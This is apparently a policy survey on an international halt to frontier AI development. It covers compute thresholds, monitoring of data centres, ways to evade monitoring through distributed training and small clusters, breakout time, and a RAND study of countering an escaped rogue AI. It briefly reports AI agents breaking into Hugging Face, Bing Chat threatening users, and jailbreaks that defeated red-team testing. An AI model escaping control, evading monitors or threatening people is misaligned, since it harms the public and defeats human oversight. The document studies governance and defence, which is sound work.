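Within a year, countries could probably check that large known data centres were serving customers and not training new models. Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers might need as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install simple monitoring devices outside the chips. The rest of the one-year forecast is inference. The power-meter tests of 2026 were promising but did not take place in working data centres, and a year would leave little time to find out how a determined government could fool the devices. Inspectors might therefore still need to disconnect some clusters or keep people on site.

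Rivals would need further research before they could allow some training, confirm that it stayed within agreed limits, and still keep their secrets. Harack and colleagues think this could be possible for data centres within a few years if governments make a serious effort. They expect security features not yet built into AI chips to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's stock. Neither they nor Baker and colleagues give a date by which inspectors could reliably find a small hidden cluster or a team secretly improving algorithms. Such a team may need few chips and leave few records, which suggests that research on monitoring hardware might never fully solve the problem of finding it.

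## Keeping the halt in force and ending it

A halt would weaken over time even if inspectors found every large cluster and training run, because algorithms and data keep improving. Governments would have to keep tightening the rules to keep AI from advancing, and they would need a way to decide when to relax them.

### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. If that amount falls by a factor of r every year, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP has to fall equally fast to keep forbidding the same models:

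threshold after t years = 10^24 ÷ r^t

| Yearly improvement (r) | After one year | After three years | Time to fall to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6.7 × 10^23 | 3.0 × 10^23 | 11 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4 years |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | 10^21 | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^18 | Just over a year |

The last column matters because the largest cluster that MIRI's treaty leaves unmonitored can perform 10^22 FLOP in a week. If the threshold had to fall to that level, the cluster's owner could train a model the treaty was meant to forbid.

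The threefold estimate comes from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and covers only pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. For each level of capability, it drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median line showed a 16-fold improvement each year, and an average across levels, weighted by judgement, showed 60-fold. For the following year, MIRI expected about 20-fold, with an 80% chance of between 2-fold and 200-fold.

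Most other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2-fold to 6-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6-fold, but its methods give results ranging from no improvement to 50-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold and explains why such figures deserve little trust. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models soon get near-perfect scores on the tests used to compare them, so researchers have to fit trends to a few data points.

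Tenfold progress a year would also imply that training became a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although their designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain came from better training data. Some may have come from using more compute, because certain improvements help large models much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training models of an older design alongside Transformers, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates progress at only about 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and model size stay the same.

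If these results hold for today's much larger models, a cap on compute would slow algorithmic progress, because developers could no longer get the gains that come with scale. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the Strict Threshold, so this is a long extrapolation. A cap would also do little to stop people from improving their data. They could, for example, train a new model on the output of a better one, and MIRI's treaty would leave the best existing models running.

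Those existing models do give governments some leeway. Grok 4 used 500 times as much compute as the Strict Threshold allows, so a legal training run would produce a more capable model only after algorithms had improved about 500-fold. That would take between five and six years at the threefold rate, under three years at the tenfold rate and about a year and a half at the 60-fold rate. But a company that runs an existing model can refuse dangerous requests, while an equally capable new model in someone else's hands might have no safeguards.

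### Training across many small sites

A developer could also use a lot of compute without building a large cluster. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes, rather than doing so after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes an experiment in which sites took up to 500 steps between exchanges, sent 500 times less data, and produced a model that was only slightly worse. Training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows, and a rough extrapolation suggests that a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as the same run in one place.

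*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) predicts that two groups will use such methods. Large cloud companies could link data centres in different regions, which would pose little problem for a halt because inspectors can find those data centres. Volunteers and start-ups could pool chips over the internet without central control. By the end of 2025, the largest such projects had used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute, but their compute had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates they would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they can gather enough chips to do so this decade.

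For a treaty, though, the relevant comparison is with the threshold, which is far below the frontier. Rahman (2026) reports in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half of MIRI's limit. Rahman, who works at MIRI, also simulated a well-funded developer that kept every site too small to need registering. The results suggest that such a developer could exceed the Strict Threshold and, at far greater expense, the higher thresholds in European and Californian law. The simulations rest on experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model, so the results for the largest runs are quite uncertain.

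*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a more sweeping objection from a critic named Mueller, who regards AI as "just distributed computing". On this view, controlling AI would require total control of the world's networked computers, which he considers unrealistic at best. The review calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature, and warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

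Rahman partly agrees, and expects limits on internet speed and monitoring of internet traffic to fail. But a distributed project wastes compute, so it needs more chips than a single data centre. Those chips would be hard to obtain if a register covered most of the world's supply. A distributed project also has more sites for inspectors to find and probably more staff who might talk. Rahman would combine a register with whistleblower programmes, inspections and a limit on the memory of unregistered clusters, because a site with little memory cannot hold a large model. Scher and colleagues' definition of a cluster already counts memory as well as speed.

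### New methods, and AI that does the research

Steady progress gives governments time to adjust, but a sudden advance might not. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given capability about sevenfold, equal to two years of ordinary progress. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were just as big an improvement on some tests, according to a 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Some of their ability also comes from extra compute used while they run, which a training threshold does not count. Barnett thinks inspectors might have to monitor inference if this extra compute made models dangerous, though very heavy use would probably need a large cluster that they were already watching.

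A completely different approach to AI could need so little compute that thresholds would become useless, and Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would not survive this. They think much better methods may exist, because people learn from far less data than AI models do. No one can reliably estimate how likely such a discovery is.

There is more evidence about AI that does AI research. METR found that AI help had nearly doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress. If AI also doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, a threefold yearly improvement would become ninefold, and the computation needed to match the results of 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. Epoch AI found smaller signs of help in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Codex contributors merged very demanding pieces of work on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up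 from 2% a year earlier.

It is unclear how far this could go during a halt. Epoch AI notes that if many improvements pay off only at large scale, a shortage of compute would hold back AI researchers just as it does human researchers. In another report, it argues that even millions of AI researchers would run into limits on how well they could divide up and recombine their work.

Still, if a halt leaves existing models running, researchers can keep using them. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the models of the time did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much. That judgement is much less convincing now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code. A halt ordered today would probably need rules on what companies may use their own models for, and inspectors would find those rules harder to check than a ban on training.

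### Tightening the rules

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold, as the Compute Pause Button proposes. Under MIRI's treaty, the technical body could test the models that developers train with its approval, and lower the threshold before legal training became dangerous. However, a threshold below 10^22 FLOP would cover training that small companies and universities can do on their own machines.

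Governments could also shrink the largest cluster that owners may keep unmonitored. To keep the forbidden run two years out of reach, the limit would have to fall as fast as the threshold:

after one year at threefold progress: 16 ÷ 3 ≈ 5 H100s

after three years: 16 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.6 of an H100

Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100s as a possible next threshold, though small clusters are already the hardest to find. A threshold below one H100 would start to cover powerful home computers. They doubt that governments could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

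They would therefore restrict the research itself. A division of the technical body would sort restricted work into two classes: controlled research, which scientists could do under supervision, and prohibited research, which nobody could fund, teach, publish or carry out. Each country would set up an agency to explain the rules to its scientists, punish violations and collect reports from people who made a forbidden discovery by accident.

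American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked in restricted fields, and each person's own government could send someone to attend. They would also track where these people worked and place auditors in some organisations. Supervised training runs would provide another check, since an unlisted method in the code would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

The treaty would also protect whistleblowers and their families. It would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting a violation, and member countries would offer them asylum and safe travel. The treaty would not pay whistleblowers, though countries could add rewards. Scher and colleagues worry that other governments would see payment as bribing their citizens to betray them.

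### Objections to restricting research

Scher and colleagues themselves call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". One objection is that they would suppress free speech. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Whether the act is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing AI research would affect many more people, and many would sue.

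Enforcement might also fail if too many people could break the rules. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the budget to build a frontier model. Officials could interview that many people every month, but hardly the roughly 70,000 who attend the main AI conferences. Scher and colleagues reply that most researchers want a legal, paid job, so ending the funding and publication of forbidden work would stop most of it. That is plausible for large projects, but they concede that a few people with ordinary computers might go unnoticed. Barnett adds that governments may refuse to let anyone inspect their classified research.

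The restrictions could also block useful work. The treaty permits research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, but a better way to train a drug-design model may also improve general-purpose models. Officials would have to rule on many such cases, probably with incomplete knowledge of both AI and the application.

Supporters answer that better algorithms would otherwise undo the controls on compute. Rahman, after corresponding with Scher and colleagues, assumes that software would still improve by 50% a year under their rules. At that rate, the threshold would take 11 years to fall to 10^22 FLOP, compared with four years if software improved threefold a year. Nobody has tried such restrictions on AI, so the 50% figure is untested.

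The case for limiting research is much stronger for a long halt than for a short one. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a modest cut in the computing threshold could make research limits unnecessary during a one-year halt. It would not be enough if efficiency rose 60-fold a year, a rate that current evidence does not rule out.

### States outside the agreement and states that cheat

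If the United States and China halted together, another country could still overtake them. Scher and colleagues think the next closest country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The treaty they propose would forbid members to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Members could buy chips freely, which would give other countries a reason to join. Equipment sales would need the council's consent even between members, because a country could keep making chips long after leaving the treaty, whereas chips it had bought would be useful for only a few years.

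If a member suspected another of cheating, the accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council could then order an inspection, and the country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. The council could also demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.

The draft does not stop the United States or China from using its veto on the council to block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. The rules would therefore work best against smaller countries. Enforcement between the two main rivals would depend on what each could discover with its own satellites and spies, and on how it was willing to respond.

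As a last resort, the treaty would let a member stop a dangerous project by force. It lists measures ranging from cyberattacks and chip seizures to military strikes on data centres. An attacker would have to publish its reasons, avoid civilian harm where practical, take no territory and stop once the danger had passed. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the air strikes by the United States and Israel on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges and was reportedly the work of the same two countries. They spell out the threat because they think a clear threat deters better.

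A strike could also start a war. Neither Iran nor Iraq, the other example, had nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States do. A country under attack is unlikely to feel bound by a clause against treating the strike as a provocation, and a country outside the treaty never agreed to the clause. The evidence may also be wrong. Inspectors might mistake an ordinary supercomputer for a secret training site, or a government might exaggerate a suspicion to justify an attack it already wanted. The draft claims a right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not obviously an armed attack.

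Barnett thinks that leaders worried enough to halt their own AI development would also be willing to enforce the halt on others. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes instead that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The second assumption seems safer for planning. If it is right, a long halt will last only while both governments still want it.

### Breakout time

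Breakout time is how long a country would need to build a dangerous system after deciding to break the agreement. Other countries have to notice, agree on a response and carry it out within that time.

Suppose, with an invented figure, that a dangerous model takes 10^28 FLOP to train, about 20 times as much as Grok 4. A country takes over a million H100-equivalents in its own registered data centres, well within what either the United States or China has:

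10^28 ÷ (1,000,000 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

After one year of threefold algorithmic progress, the same chips would need 39 days. After three years, they would need just over four days, less than the five the treaty gives a country to answer a complaint. A halt can therefore become fragile even if nobody cheats for years. These figures are a lower limit for this example, because a real project would also need time for experiments and might fail.

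Governments could lengthen breakout time by destroying the chips and closing the factories, since a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues rejected this because the world would lose the use of existing AI. They would instead gather the chips into sites that are easy to watch and disable, and let the council cap yearly chip production. They also mention giving several governments control over whether chips run, and putting important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the treaty.

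The rules for leaving affect breakout time too. Under MIRI's draft, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters before leaving. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, so a determined government might leave without giving up its chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends only four months' notice, so that members could leave quickly enough to stay ahead of an outsider that was about to catch up.

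### Deciding when to end it

Few plans explain how a halt would end. The July 2026 paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examined eight international agreements, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the ozone layer, and found that none specified what would have to be achieved for the agreement to end. The agreements mostly set out how a country could leave early.

Governments would first have to agree on what the halt was for. One might fear that AI will escape human control, another that terrorists will use it to make a plague, and a third that it will cause mass unemployment. Progress on one of these problems would not satisfy a government worried about another. The paper grades several possible conditions for relaxing the limits by how well they track the real danger, how easily countries could verify them, how much freedom they leave each country, and whether earlier treaties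 offer a good precedent.

| Condition for relaxing the halt | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
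| Progress in preparing for advanced AI | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Conditions for ending a halt are most closely tied to the danger when they are based on preparation, which includes both safety research and plans for the effects on society. Most of MIRI's conditions are of this kind. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for several years of success in alignment research, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, internationally monitored AI project.

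A test result may mislead even when it sounds convincing. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes an AI system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours, with no one getting it to give harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Governments that had made the first result their condition for relaxing the halt would have relaxed it too early. Researchers would also have to do most of their testing on older models, and Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in more capable ones.

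A halt could also go on too long. Experts asked to certify that AI is safe may never feel sure enough, and a country that is behind in AI may like the halt and refuse to end it. If the halt were set to end after a period without incidents, someone who wanted it to continue could cause one. Meanwhile, people would go without the benefits of better AI, and a secret project might be catching up. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders could one day have to choose between that risk and abandoning the treaty themselves.

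The paper proposes a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. The member countries would then have to agree on those conditions. If they could not, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. MIRI's treaty has no end date. It provides for a review conference every three years, but only the council could change the treaty, by consensus.

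Deadlock therefore has opposite results under the two designs. A country that wants to resume development can mostly just wait for the halt to expire under the five-year plan, while under MIRI's, a country that wants the halt to continue can veto ending it. A government that fears superintelligence above all should prefer MIRI's rule, and one that fears a permanent halt should prefer the expiry date. The United States and China might find an agreement with an expiry date easier to sign, since neither would be giving the other a lasting veto over its industry.

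### Resuming without a race

An expiry date would create its own danger, because developers who expected the halt to end would spend its last months buying chips, collecting data and planning large training runs. Each would fear that its rivals were doing the same, and all of them would want to start training as soon as the halt ended.

Algorithmic progress during a halt could also cause the sudden leap that Lifland warns of. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year through a five-year halt, a training run as large as Grok 4's would then be as effective as one with 243 times as much compute at the start of the halt (3^5). At Rahman's assumed rate of 50% a year, the multiple would be about 8. Such a leap could leave less time for safety testing than if there had been no halt. Limits on research would make the leap smaller, which is a reason to keep them until the halt ends.

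*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes raising the compute limit in steps. If the limit tripled every six months, for example, it would take about three years to climb from 10^24 FLOP to the size of Grok 4's training run. Evaluators could study the models from each step before governments allowed the next, and inspectors would stay in the data centres throughout. A country might still start a training run above the limit instead of waiting for the next step, but its rivals would see that it had.

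The paper also considers a single global AI project, which would have no rivals and would let its members decide together how fast to develop AI. Everyone else would remain under the original limits. Such a project would need more cooperation than governments have perhaps ever managed. If it succeeded, it could become more powerful than any of the countries that created it. It would still need its own rules for when to stop.

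## Whether to act before harm or after it

The rules for ending a halt matter only if governments start one in time. Many people who write about AI policy expect governments to act only after AI has done serious harm, and some also think governments should wait until then. People often confuse the prediction about what governments will do with the judgement about how much evidence would justify a halt.

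Whether governments should halt AI development now is a separate question from how they might react to a later scare. Scher and colleagues want a halt now but admit that the political will does not exist, so they drafted their treaty partly for leaders to negotiate over once alarmed. A sceptic might think that governments should wait for better evidence and still worry that they will panic after the first frightening incident.

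### The case for waiting

Predictions of AI catastrophe have no track record. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* that "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects this and similar statements in order to answer them. In one, the investor Martin Casado argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand how much danger AI adds to that of ordinary computer systems. In another, seventeen researchers argued that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence, and few policies would be more committal than a worldwide halt.

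In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and public institutions are slow to change how they work. If so, people will have time to notice problems and adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty through research and to make society more resilient, for example by strengthening its defences against cyberattacks. They think limits on who may build powerful AI would be hard to enforce and would leave the world dependent on a few companies, so one company's failure could do more damage.

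A halt that starts too early could use up the political support for a later one. Suppose governments could sustain only one halt, for five years. If they imposed it while models were still harmless, they could not impose another when dangerous ones arrived. Waiting might also let them design a better halt, because they would know more about how AI fails.

Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence is biased, partly because companies control so much of it. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, so a government that acts only on measured harm will neglect the harms that are hard to measure.

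A good safety record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Even if each flight had a 10% chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would not be surprising:

0.9^9 ≈ 39%

Casper and colleagues also distrust some of the people who ask for more evidence. Five of the seventeen researchers had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, and their article did not disclose those ties. In 1965, a cancer doctor similarly told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

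The argument for waiting for better evidence is not wrong about AI just because the tobacco industry misused it. Casper and colleagues mainly propose rules that would help governments gather evidence, so their reply is strong against people who oppose such rules but does much less to justify a halt. Someone could agree with all of it and still want better evidence before stopping the whole AI industry.

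The case for acting before harm depends heavily on what counts as evidence, as California's experience shows. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, and called for rules based on empirical evidence, though he agreed in his veto message that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. The experts he then asked for advice wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which counts simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and lessons from other industries as evidence alongside observed harm. Newsom signed SB 53 a few months later, before any catastrophe had occurred, but the law mostly requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents.

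### Losses that governments could not reverse

Governments can lift an unnecessary halt, but they may not be able to undo what happens while they wait to impose one. Barnett's *The Closing Window* lists fifteen developments that would make a later halt harder or impossible and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new approaches to AI; the creation of a dangerous model, its release, or the release of an AI that can run without people |
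| Difficult to reverse | Untracked chips; chip factories in many more places; training across small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Ways around chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; refusal to accept inspections; unwillingness to punish violators |

A halt also risks irreversible harm, because people may die of diseases that better AI would have helped to cure. Barnett's list is still a good reason not to treat waiting as neutral. Three of the five developments in the top row concern dangerous or self-sufficient models, and governments can prevent those only by acting before anyone trains such a model.

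A company cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model's weights. Barnett adds that even a tamper-proof record of the training run would not be enough, because someone might recover the weights from physical signals the chips give off. The developer could recover them more easily than an outsider, since it has the hardware. Other countries would therefore have to monitor the developer indefinitely, and someone might have taken a copy before the monitoring began.

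They would also have to monitor inference on much smaller clusters. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights of a one-terabyte model, like the leading open ones, would fit on very few chips:

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 12.5, so 13 chips

Thirteen H100s could hold the weights of such a model, though running it would take some extra memory. MIRI's proposed treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. If a model of that size were dangerous, inspectors would have to search for the hardest clusters to find, and governments might have to restrict what people do with AI they already use.

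Barnett's other reason for acting early is that governments could lose the ability to stop AI and find out only later. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and before a developer trains a model, nobody knows what it will be able to do.

That argument alone would also have justified a halt in 2016, when people could not see a point of no return either and a halt would have achieved little. Because people cannot see the point, Barnett also cannot show that it is near. His case is much stronger when he adds measurable trends, such as chip smuggling and the growing share of AI research done by AI.

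Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes models that could substantially help to build a catastrophically harmful successor. He assumes that today's models do not meet this definition, which would let people keep using them during a halt. That assumption is questionable if AI help has nearly doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, as METR found.

### If a dangerous AI has already spread

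Waiting would be less dangerous if governments could defeat a dangerous AI after it had escaped. In a RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three ways the United States might try to do so alone and at short notice. He assumed that the AI had spread around the world, or was about to, and threatened humanity or the survival of the US government.

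The US could explode nuclear warheads in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that strong coverage of the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. A windowless building with metal sides would weaken the pulse tenfold, so the chips in a data centre might survive even if the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike.

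Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but probably incomplete. It has more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 existing or planned undersea cables, and companies also have private links. The US might find it easier to shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them American and the rest in allied countries. But a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet.

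Vermeer's third option is to fight the rogue AI with specialised software. One kind would copy itself onto computers and use up the processing power the AI needs. Another would hunt the AI down and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. A hunting program with enough freedom to defeat the AI might itself be hard to control.

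He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that prevention is therefore essential. He calls the analysis preliminary, and it leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres. It also does not compare methods of prevention, so it supports acting before an AI escapes but does not show that a halt is the best way to prevent an escape. The study does not estimate how likely an escape is.

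### A simple model of waiting

An illustration with invented numbers can show where the two sides disagree. Suppose that governments wait for a warning serious enough to make them halt AI development. Such warnings arrive at an average rate of w a year, and catastrophes at a rate of h. If a warning comes first, the halt works with probability s. Waiting therefore succeeds with probability:

s × w ÷ (w + h)

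With w = 0.3, h = 0.05 and s = 0.7, governments can expect a warning about every three years and a catastrophe about every twenty:

0.7 × 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.05) = 0.6

Waiting has a 60% chance of success in this example. The table changes one number at a time.

| Assumption | w | h | s | Chance that waiting succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 60% |
| Catastrophe is much less likely | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 68% |
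| Governments heed only a third as many warnings | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 47% |
| A halt usually fails after a warning | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 26% |
| A halt nearly always works after a warning | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 77% |

People argue most about h. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is a rate of about 0.01 a year. Cutting h from 0.05 to 0.01 improves the result by only eight percentage points, while plausible changes in s make a much larger difference. Two people who agree on the danger could still disagree about waiting if only one of them expects a halt to work after a warning.

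They may also disagree about w, which counts only warnings that lead governments to order a halt. Several alarming incidents occurred in the summer of 2026, but none led to a halt. Someone who believes in slow adaptation would expect many small accidents before any large one, and would therefore expect w to be high. Someone who fears an AI that hides its intentions would expect few warnings.

Barnett's argument means that s also falls over time, as chips spread and algorithms improve. If it shrinks at a rate of d a year, the formula becomes:

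s × w ÷ (w + h + d)

With d = 0.2, the chance that a halt would work falls by about 18% a year, and the chance that waiting succeeds drops from 60% to 38%. In this model, a gradual loss of control over chips and algorithms lowers the chance of success as much as an equal increase in the rate of catastrophe.

The model leaves out the downsides of halting. It also counts a failed halt as a failure even if AI would never have caused a catastrophe, which is unfair to people who think AI is fairly safe. A low figure for waiting does not prove that governments should act now. If leaders ordered a halt without public support and it had only a 40% chance of lasting, waiting would still be the better choice at the model's starting values, so supporters of early action need to show that an early halt would last.

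### Preparing now and halting on agreed signs

Many people in this debate take the middle position that governments should prepare now and halt AI development only if they see agreed signs of danger. Barnett's recommendations are close to this. He wants governments to find AI chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, develop monitoring, and learn more about what companies' models can do. He would also discourage direct sales of chips to small buyers, who could rent them through the cloud instead. None of this stops AI development, and he expects the costs to be relatively small.

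In the model, preparation raises s and slows its decline. If it raised s to 0.9 and cut d from 0.2 to 0.05, the chance of success would rise from 38% to just over two-thirds. Preparation is also useful to people who expect no emergency, because governments can use chip records to catch smugglers and incident reports to improve security.

The promise to halt is the weak point, because governments may agree on a warning sign in advance and then dispute whether they have seen it. They could make such a dispute less likely by deciding beforehand what the test is, who judges the result and what the response will be. A law could also make a halt the default, for example by banning models above a certain size from a fixed date unless an independent body had approved them.

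At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI developers promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set. Twelve companies later published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses these frameworks against 65 criteria to determine what each one commits its company to do. New laws increasingly rely on the frameworks, so vague promises in them could weaken the laws too.

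OpenAI's promise to stop developing a model at "Critical" risk has had the clearest test. After the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, several outside experts thought the incident might have met that condition (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI did not confirm this, but it deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). A few weeks later, it was also unclear whether Astra had reached "Critical" risk, and OpenAI kept developing it.

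OpenAI therefore took costly precautions without declaring that the condition had been met, which is better than ignoring the promise. But the company wrote the condition, held most of the evidence and judged its own case, so the episode gives little reason to think a rival government would trust such a promise. An international commitment would need a judge who would not lose money by ruling that its condition had been met.

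### Four precedents

The response to Chernobyl fits the prediction that governments will act only after harm. A reactor at the Soviet power station exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Swedish workers had detected radiation. Five months later, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions, one requiring early notice of nuclear accidents and one arranging help for the countries affected. They moved quickly partly because the agency had already drawn up guidelines on both subjects.

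But the conventions did not shut down any reactors. Chernobyl's other reactors went back into service, and the last ran until 2000. The disaster therefore led to something more like the US-China incident channel than a halt. People who plan to wait for a catastrophe before acting may not get the policy they want.

In 1995, after a campaign by the Red Cross and others, governments adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. No army had yet made regular use of them. The campaigners could describe the injury exactly, so governments didn't need to wait until thousands of soldiers had been blinded. Armies also gave up little, because they could keep using lasers to measure distances and guide weapons.

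Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol before ozone loss had caused skin cancer on a large scale. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most spray cans containing them in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed under the protocol to halve production of the main gases. They later tightened the agreement to phase the gases out completely. It helped that researchers could measure the damage and that industry could develop substitutes.

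In July 1974, before any accident had occurred, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked fellow scientists to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, researchers everywhere complied. A conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety rules in February 1975, and the US government issued formal guidelines the next year. Later evidence suggested that the danger was smaller than Berg's group had feared, and the authorities relaxed the rules.

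Both sides can cite that last case as support. The alarm was largely false, but the moratorium delayed some experiments by only about seven months. It had a planned end and affected a small community that depended heavily on public money, whereas a halt on AI could last for years and would affect some of the world's richest companies.

These four famous cases aren't a representative sample, but they show that action doesn't always have to wait for harm. The early action was easier because people had to give up relatively little. AI is a much harder case because they would have to give up much more. Axios put the share of the American stock market tied to expectations about AI at roughly 40%.

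### What governments did in 2026

American officials acted before serious harm in 2026, but they restricted individual models without stopping anyone from training better ones. In June they forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline because of what the models might help hackers do. According to Nolan, they also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after finding similar capabilities.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of slowing down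 later, with someone outside the companies to check that every company did.

Amodei went further on 12 September, warning that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He called for a joint slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him. Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

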